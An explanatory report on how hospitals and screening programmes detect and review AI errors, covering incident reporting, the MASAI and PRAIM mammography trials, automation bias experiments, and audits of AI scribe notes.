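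Confidentiality can leave families without an explanation, but a hospital can tell the family what happened and still keep the staff's discussion private. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes frameworks in Australia and Canada for telling patients openly about harm, and Canadian guidelines that let hospitals reimburse some of a patient's expenses without admitting liability.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report errors and hazards to NASA, which has no power over their licences, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA can telephone a reporter for missing details, which a hospital can't do with an anonymous report. It then removes the reporter's name before sharing the report. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for accidents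 or crimes.

Radiologists have changed their reviews for similar reasons. In RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology launched in 2002, a radiologist reading a new scan also scored a colleague's interpretation of an earlier one. Critics complained that scores varied from one reviewer to another and that grading made colleagues defensive. Many departments now use peer learning instead, in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including impressive catches. The original reader receives private feedback, and the group discusses the cases without names or scores.

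Peer learning gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but a department cannot calculate a miss rate from the cases because radiologists choose which ones to submit. Voluntary reports in aviation have the same limitation, since nobody knows how many events go unreported. An institution that also wants to know its error rate has to check a random sample of its work.

### Finding the cases in which AI played a part

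The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, receives about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses each year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the reporting system for any mention of AI and found none (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026). Yet staff were using AI for clinical work. Of 135 prompts they had shared on an internal application, 56 were for writing clinical notes.

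The absence of reports is poor evidence that the tools were safe. The reporting system had no category for AI, and nothing in a patient's record showed whether AI had helped to write it. A safety manager might file a case under what happened to the patient, such as a late diagnosis, without recognising AI's part in it. The agency's patient-safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but no decision followed.

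The agency applied safeguards such as testing and monitoring to its AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, but not to general chat tools that staff used for similar work. Its AI leaders compared those tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text instead of finding existing pages. After the inspectors raised concerns, the agency planned to add an AI category, train staff to report AI-related events, and consider AI as a possible factor in root cause analyses. It aims to finish integrating AI risks into its safety programmes by April 2027.

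*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, advises US hospitals to treat AI errors like other safety events, record them in existing incident systems, and share them confidentially with an independent body such as a patient safety organisation. Its examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update. If the AI is a regulated medical device, it advises hospitals to use the Food and Drug Administration's reporting channels as well.

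All of this is voluntary, which the two organisations defend as a way to learn from errors without burdening hospitals or stifling innovation. The Joint Commission has since introduced a voluntary certification, intended for small rural clinics as well as large health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Certification may encourage hospitals to set up reviews, but *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that evidence that such governance reduces harm is still limited.

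In August 2026 ECRI expanded its confidential reporting network, which dates from 1972, to include AI errors. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common errors are, but it is worrying that a third of the respondents, most of them such managers, could not tell whether they had seen one.

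Near misses seem especially likely to go unreported. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the Food and Drug Administration about devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. In CHARMED, where reviewers searched the charts themselves, about half of the adverse events were near misses. The studies differ in what they counted, but a gap this large suggests that staff rarely report an AI error they have caught.

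### The records a review needs

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note and a doctor signs it. The note lists a patient's daily dose of a drug as 50 mg when the patient takes 5 mg, and a second doctor prescribes from it. Reviewers cannot tell from the signed note alone where the error came from.

| What the hospital keeps | What reviewers can find out |
|---|---|
| Recording or transcript, and any records the software used | Whether the patient said 5 mg, and whether the software received the right information |
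| Software version, instructions and settings | Which other notes the same system produced |
| The draft before anyone changed it | Whether the AI or the doctor introduced the error |
| The doctor's edits and the time of signing | Whether the doctor corrected other things but missed this one |
| The signed note and later orders | Whether anyone acted on the error |

Reviewers who have only the signed note will probably blame the doctor, whose name is on it. Some scribe products discard the recording, so reviewers must rely on what the doctor and patient remember. Doctors may also hesitate to report an AI error in a note they signed, since the report would show that they missed it.

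A study in 16 Kenyan clinics compared an AI system's outputs with the final records. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from the system in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) got past the clinicians and into the final documentation.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events attributed to the AI. A harmful output, a clinician's acceptance of it and an injury to the patient are separate events, and a review needs a record of each.

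Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that every incident report name the product and version and include the input, the output, the user's response, the event's severity and whether it has happened before. Where possible, the report should also give the number of times staff used the tool, so that analysts can calculate a rate. An organisation that removes the hospital's name from a confidential report to protect its staff should keep the software's name and version, because otherwise nobody can connect the same fault at two hospitals.

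### Running the case again

When AI software makes an error, reviewers can give it the same input many times and count how often the error recurs. They can't do this with a doctor, who can't return to the same consultation with no memory of what followed. Reviewers can also change one detail of the input, such as the background noise or the order of the patient's drugs, to find out what triggers the error. After a repair, they can rerun the case along with other saved cases to check that the repair works and hasn't caused new errors.

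Many AI systems give varying answers to the same input, so a few correct reruns prove little. If an error appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An error that appears in 2% of runs has only a 33% chance of appearing in 20 reruns. Reviewers would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Reviewers also need the version of the software that made the mistake, which the vendor may have replaced. Nearly 45% of the radiology AI devices in an analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite had received software updates. Rerunning the software also can't show why the doctor signed the note. Reviewers still have to ask the doctor, with the same problems of memory and blame that affect other reviews.

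### One fault at many hospitals

A doctor's misunderstanding mostly affects that doctor's own patients, but a fault in an AI product can affect every hospital that uses it. Such a fault is a common cause of failure, like the belief that Citibank's three reviewers shared, but on a much larger scale. Yet each hospital may see too few cases to notice a pattern.

Suppose a fault spoils one note in 10,000, and staff notice and report one in 20 of the spoiled notes. A hospital that produces 2,000 notes a week would have a spoiled note about every five weeks but report one only about every two years. If 200 such hospitals use the product, together they would produce 40 spoiled notes a week and report two. An organisation that collects all the reports could spot the pattern within weeks, while each hospital would still treat its single report as an isolated slip.

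Once reviewers find such a fault, they should search for other patients it has affected. This is practical only if hospitals can identify which notes AI helped to write and which version of the AI was used. The veterans' hospitals could not do this.

The review also needs someone with the power to change the system. A hospital can retrain its doctors but usually cannot alter a vendor's model. If the vendor takes no part, the committee may only remind doctors to read their notes more carefully, the kind of weak action that Hibbert's team found so often. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend clear channels for hospitals to report problems to vendors and for vendors to warn hospitals of updates that might require a fresh check. Until the vendor fixes the problem, the hospital needs someone who can switch off the faulty feature or return to an earlier version. The vendor's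 fix can protect patients at every hospital that uses the product, but a bad update can spread just as widely, so hospitals should test each update on saved cases before relying on it.

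## Two readers for every mammogram, and AI as one of them

Hospitals that review adverse events rarely know how many errors went unnoticed. Breast screening programmes can estimate that number better, because a cancer that readers miss on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is often found within a few years. Screening also has a long-established second check, in which two readers examine each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that most European programmes use two readers, whereas one is the norm in the United States. Researchers have tested AI as an aid to the two readers and as a replacement for one of them.

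### What the second reader adds

Each reader decides whether the image looks normal or the programme should recall the woman for further tests. If the readers disagree, someone else has to settle the matter. In Germany, both readers discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes 46 English centres, of which 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group.

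*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* is a Dutch study in which no such step followed the second reading. The first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. They recalled between six and seven women without cancer for each extra cancer they found, compared with fewer than four for the first readers.

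Arbitration improves that trade-off. *Double Reading Improves Breast Cancer Screening* (Radiology Monthly, 2019) reports figures from a study of 805,206 women in England by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. Yet the second reader alone had spotted 627, or about 9%, of the 7,055 cancers the centres found.

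The centres therefore found more cancers than the first readers alone and recalled fewer women. They could not have achieved both by recalling women only when both readers wanted to, or whenever either one did. The centres spend their extra effort on the cases where readers disagree, which are the doubtful ones. The comparison with a single reader is hypothetical, though, because every first reader knew that a colleague would also look.

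The extra cancers that the second reader found tended to be smaller and of lower grade. About 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, exposes her to unnecessary treatment.

### Hiding the first reader's answer

In English centres, the second reader may or may not see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues compared the two arrangements among 1.12 million women. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader for only 34% of the women.

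When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that decision and 70% if they could not. Seeing the decision made almost no difference when the first reader had not recalled her. Second readers who could see a recall sometimes went along with it, so a doubtful case could skip arbitration.

Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader worked blind and 4.16% otherwise, with no clear difference in cancers found. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, even though they made their decisions first. Another study found that in the Dutch programme, which had no arbitration, blind double reading detected 83% of cancers and non-blind reading 76%, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of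 harmless tissue. Earlier European guidance recommended blinding, but Cooper and colleagues found that the latest version kept the recommendation only for research.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could be used to select which images need a second human reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

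A commercial system called Transpara gave each image in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of images at each score. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On images scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading. However, they could see the scores from the start and were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so their readings were partly primed by the software. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

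| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

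The AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of needless recalls. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The researchers found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless.

### What interval cancers reveal

A higher count of cancers found doesn't by itself show that a check has improved, because recalling more women with harmless growths also raises the count. Interval cancers are a better test of what the check missed. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They come to light whatever the readers thought of the image, often because the woman notices a symptom. They are also typically more aggressive. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer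 screening*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls their frequency "a central measure" of how well screening works. Most other second checks have no comparable measure. For example, if two nurses approve a wrong dose and the patient seems well, the hospital may never find out.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final MASAI results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59), but these numbers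 are small and the researchers did not test the differences statistically.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. From the counts in the table, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported reading (338 ÷ (338 + 82)) and 73.8% without it (262 ÷ (262 + 93)). But AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening and left only 11 fewer to appear afterwards. The other 65 are probably a mixture of cancers that the next screening would have found, cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance. Women may benefit from earlier detection of the first kind but are harmed by detection of the second. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

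Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see nothing abnormal in 69% of the cases and possible signs of cancer in the other 31%, a share that hindsight may have inflated.

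Radiologists who never see each other's answers still tend to overlook the same faint signs, and these figures allow a rough estimate of how often. When Cooper's second readers worked blind, the centres found 3,355 cancers among 382,490 women. First readers spotted 3,066 of them and second readers 3,226. If the two readers' misses had been independent, only about 13 further cancers would have escaped both, or 0.03 per 1,000 women. The double-read group in MASAI had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. If 31% of those were visible on the earlier image, about 0.5 visible cancers per 1,000 women went undetected, some 16 times the rate expected from independent misses. Differences between the two countries, and cancers that arbitration wrongly dismissed, could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

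A third radiologist would miss many of the same cancers as the first two, but AI may miss fewer of them. Eisemann and colleagues cite evidence that AI detects 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that radiologists missed but were visible in retrospect.

Experts disagree about whether programmes should give up some of their second readers. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. But in July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* still suggested that programmes should not replace double reading with AI-supported single reading. The guidelines favour adding AI to double reading, and rate the evidence on both points as very uncertain. MASAI is stronger evidence than that rating implies, because about nine-tenths of the images in its AI group were each read by only one radiologist. But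 it is a single trial, with 16 radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI product.

### A safety net that waits for the radiologist

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every image. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each image, a radiologist could choose ordinary viewing software or software with AI support from the company Vara. At least one reader used the AI for 260,739 women.

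The AI software tagged the least suspicious images as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5% of images, but displayed an alert only after the radiologist had called one of them normal. It then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| What happened in the AI group | Number of women |
|---|---|
| AI judged the image highly suspicious | 3,959 |
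| Radiologist called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

The order matters because radiologists had to search the image and commit to an answer without knowing whether the AI had found anything. Seeing the AI's suggestion first can steer the search or end it early. Showing it afterward also leaves a record of two separate answers, so researchers can count what the radiologist missed and the AI caught.

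The alert could prompt a radiologist to look again at an image that had seemed normal, but it never gave a reason to drop a suspicion the radiologist already had. A false alert therefore added some reading time and perhaps a needless recall. Alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of the women, and about one in eleven alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists had much more reason to read them than the pharmacists in San Francisco had to read theirs.

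Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because the other radiologist reading the same image might have caught some of them.

The "normal" tags fit less well with the idea of an independent first reading, because radiologists saw them before reading the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert. This may be a sensible use of time or a sign of automation bias, and the study does not show which. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged images to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of those women, and 20 had cancer. Human readers therefore found cancers in images the AI had cleared with high confidence, at a rate of one for about every 95 recalls.

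### What PRAIM's design leaves open

After adjustment, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The difference in detection depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

The difference arose because radiologists decided when to use the AI. Some read the images tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group and made the AI look less useful than it was. The researchers learned of the habit while collecting data and adjusted for it by giving most weight to images that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given who was reading and how the AI had tagged the image.

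Further tests supported the adjusted result, but an adjustment can only account for recorded factors. If radiologists turned to the AI when they felt tired, or when an image looked odd in a way the tag didn't reflect, no analysis of these data would reveal it. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

Eisemann and colleagues had also not yet followed the women for long enough to count interval cancers, so nobody can say how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected had flagged real cancers. Overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in MASAI because in situ cancers made up more than half of the estimated increase.

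### AI in place of one radiologist

A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD used AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that any image it scored above a set risk level went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists thought it normal. The researchers could then work out how different combinations of readers would have performed. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

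Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI saves less work than it seems to, because the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a 38% increase in arbitration. One would expect more disagreement with a reader that makes different mistakes, but radiologists have to find the time to resolve it.

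### When the AI is wrong

Screening trials measure the average effect of AI across all cases, while laboratory experiments can show what happens when it is wrong. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) summarised the best-known experiment, from that year, as showing that wrong advice could impair radiologists at every level of expertise. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but gives little indication of how often a real product misleads them.

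In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers with a real AI product. Ten experienced British screening readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Without AI, the typical reader found 71% of these. When the AI showed nothing wrong, the figure fell to 39%.

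Pharmacies have no such measurement of how well people still catch the errors their AI misses. The effect on the whole system depends on how common those errors are. If an AI misses 20 of every 100 cancers, a fall in readers' detection of those 20 from 71% to 39% loses about six cancers. The AI would still increase the total detected if its prompts raised detection of the other 80 by more than eight percentage points. MASAI's overall gain is therefore compatible with large losses among the cancers the AI missed, and would not reveal them.

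The same readers did better with AI even when it raised false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms where the AI had marked something, they correctly cleared 21% working alone and 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, which six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall without AI. Only two did so when the AI gave its marks low suspicion scores, which the readers may have taken as reassurance. All of them read the images without AI first, so some of the changes between rounds could also come from having seen the images before.

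In a second experiment from 2026, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested whether it matters when radiologists see the AI's advice. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and in 34% when they saw it after recording their own opinion. Asking for their opinion first kept a record of it but made them only slightly less likely to follow the altered advice.

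That finding is not a serious objection to PRAIM's safety net, because the safety net's alerts, unlike Pesapane's altered advice, cannot lead a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion. A bad alert leads at worst to an unnecessary recall, and a consensus conference reviews the case first. The conferences turned down about half of the cases in which a radiologist had accepted an alert.

Both rates roughly halved when Pesapane's team added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, though practice may have helped, since the heatmap session came last. The study had six readers, who received far more wrong advice than a working product would give, so the exact percentages matter less than the similarity between the two orders.

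People also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from AI as when it came from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

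### Why screening suits AI

Reading a screening mammogram is a narrow task that ends in a decision about whether to recall the woman. When AI marks a spot, a radiologist can usually judge it in a minute or two. Checking a full diagnosis, however, takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez suggests this may explain why, in an older trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test that explanation.

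Screening programmes also settled disagreements between readers long before AI. When an AI disagrees with a radiologist, they can treat it like any other second reader and send the case to the people whose job is to decide it.

Finally, screening programmes can check readings against outcomes. Biopsies show within weeks whether a recall was justified, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that everyone missed. But by the time a programme learns what one version of an AI missed, its radiologists may already be using another. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, while Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

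## Doctors signing notes written by AI

When software drafts a clinical note, the main safeguard is the doctor who reads and signs it. Unlike a mammogram reading, the note contains dozens of statements about symptoms, medicines, findings and plans, and no biopsy or cancer registry later shows which of them were wrong.

### From recording to signature

An AI scribe records the consultation, and speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note, usually under standard headings. One common format, SOAP, has four: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment (the likely diagnosis) and plan (the next steps). *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a comparison in which products had a draft ready about a minute after a 15-minute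 visit. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and it becomes part of the patient's record.

Errors can enter at every step. The microphone may not pick up a quiet answer, the speech recognition may get a drug's name wrong, and the language model may leave something out or make something up. The model can also fill a gap in the transcript with a fluent sentence that gives no sign that anything was uncertain.

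By signing, the doctor accepts the note as an accurate account of the visit and takes responsibility for it. Other clinicians will prescribe from it, and insurers will pay claims based on it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *One note in three* that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation is not classed as a medical device, because a clinician is meant to review the summary. Australia's regulator uses a different test. Its device rules exclude software that only transcribes a conversation but cover software that suggests a diagnosis the clinician never stated.

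### An audit of three products

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues published the most detailed audit so far of errors by AI scribes. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products. Fifty-seven were recordings of British primary-care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote themselves. One product wrote each note in two styles, and the audit covered 565 notes in total.

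AI models did most of the checking. One model went through every note twelve times, eleven of them looking for a particular kind of failure, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The 5,898 it rated as more important went to two models from different developers, which were told to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived were spread over 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure (confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

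Doctors then checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician who had no part in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

Several passes could report the same mistake, so the number of distinct errors is smaller than the number of findings. The five largest groups were:

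| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A man called John Smith became a 32-year-old woman |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The note gave advice for gastroenteritis but never named it |
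| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | A note of a telephone call described a rash as if the doctor had seen it |

Some of the medication errors could easily harm a patient. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

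In the telephone consultations, two of the three products recorded what patients said about themselves as the doctor's findings. This happened in the rash case even though the doctor had said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Other notes recorded plans as already carried out, such as an ECG that the patient still had to book. One doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied.

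None of the products had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%, so these errors don't account for all of the headline figure. The share in a clinic with linked records could differ from 24.8%, because a record wouldn't prevent all of these errors and might introduce others.

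The audit has larger limits. The notes did not come from live care, where consultations are longer, messier and more varied. The failure rate also depended heavily on the material, ranging from 43.4% of notes on the British recordings to 13.5% on ten of the researchers' own scenarios, so the 31.3% average applies only to this mixture. Nobody signed these notes, so the audit includes some errors that a doctor's review would have caught.

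### Why the count depends on the reviewer

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their own strictness affected the result. They gave 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, back to the harsher of their two models with the same evidence and settings but a new instruction. The model had first been told to reject every candidate error it could. It was now told to uphold any error that a sensible colleague would ask to have fixed before the note was filed, however small or debatable.

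| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction yielded all the findings the full panel had kept, plus 889 more. A researcher could therefore report that about a quarter of the same notes contain an error, or that nearly all do. Using a different model with the same strict instruction doubles the share of notes flagged.

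The strict figure is a reasonable floor for errors that are hard to dispute, and the lenient one is closer to what a careful colleague might flag, but neither is the true rate. Doctors may lean towards the lenient standard. The two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rejected despite rating them important, and they considered every one a genuine error. But between them they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these sessions. Each item came with a description of the supposed mistake, so the clinicians were primed and may simply have tended to agree.

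The standard used also changes which errors appear common. In three earlier audits with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% here. The strict panel confirmed a quarter of the alleged inventions but only 6% of the alleged omissions, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing detail wasn't needed. It also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, possibly in a section where the next doctor wouldn't look.

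NHS England tells organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. Without an agreed way of counting them, a supplier can give almost any number. A hospital that wants to compare two products therefore has to run both on the same consultations and have the same reviewer count errors and omissions using the same instructions.

### Notes that people write

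Doctors made mistakes in notes long before AI, but the audit included no human-written notes for comparison. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 notes by clinicians against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The British notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies and the American ones 7.1, and more than half of those in the British notes were missing facts. AI models did this checking too, but under a different instruction from the audit's, so the difference between 100% and 31.3% doesn't show that the software writes better notes.

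Studies that compare AI notes with human ones tend to favour the human ones. In UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), thirty raters compared notes by eleven AI products and eighteen clinicians for five standardised visits, without knowing who had written each note. They rated the AI notes less thorough, less well organised and less useful. One vendor's own evaluation found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. Reviewers will find invented content in almost any set of notes, including doctors' own, if they apply a sensitive enough standard.

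*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. Six doctors had written notes on the same cases by hand, and in 21 of the 36 relevant notes they had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers inferred that the missing items were not very important. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the doctors and the AI tended to overlook the same important items. A doctor who tends to leave something out will seldom notice when the AI does too.

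The useful comparison for a hospital is between an AI-drafted note signed by a doctor and the note that doctor would have written alone in the time available. None of these studies compares the two on live patients.

### Signing as a primed check

A doctor who opens a draft sees the software's answer first, much like the nurse whose colleague holds up a syringe and says it contains 5 units. But the doctor also took part in the consultation, and what they remember of it is separate evidence. That memory is best right after the visit. By the evening, after twenty patients, the doctor may be reconstructing the conversation partly from the draft, which makes their memory a less independent check on it.

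Doctors checking a note from memory can catch false statements more easily than omissions. If the note says "no known allergies", the words prompt the doctor to recall whether the patient mentioned any. If the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the note says nothing about allergies, the doctor has to remember it unprompted and then notice that it's missing. A list of five medicines looks equally complete whether the patient takes five or six. *For the record* gives much the same reason why omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

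Doctors also disagree about what a note should contain. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Both thought 71 were clinically meaningful, but they disagreed about whether another 70 were meaningful gaps or acceptable brevity. Any figure for how many omissions doctors catch therefore depends on who decided what counted as an omission.

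### What doctors catch

The best-known experiment on this question, from 2025, used messages to patients instead of notes. Twenty primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The errors were a wrong drug name, outdated vaccination advice, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

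At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty message unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. With a miss rate of 65%, two doctors reviewing each message independently would both miss about 42% of the errors.

Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in the experiment found about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, which doesn't support the idea that omissions are harder to catch. But a doctor could spot these omissions from general medical knowledge, such as knowing that a message about a swollen leg ought to mention blood clots. That knowledge wouldn't help a doctor notice that a note leaves out a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned. All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results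 don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

Reviewers did better with the source in front of them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a small study in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries and found 50.4% of the omissions. When software highlighted passages in the source that the summary had probably left out, the clinicians themselves found 60.3%, and the reviews took no longer. The highlights and the clinicians together caught 79.0%, so the clinicians apparently passed over many omissions that the software had highlighted. Three reviewers are too few to establish a general rate, but without the highlights they missed about half the omissions, even though they had better conditions than most doctors signing notes.

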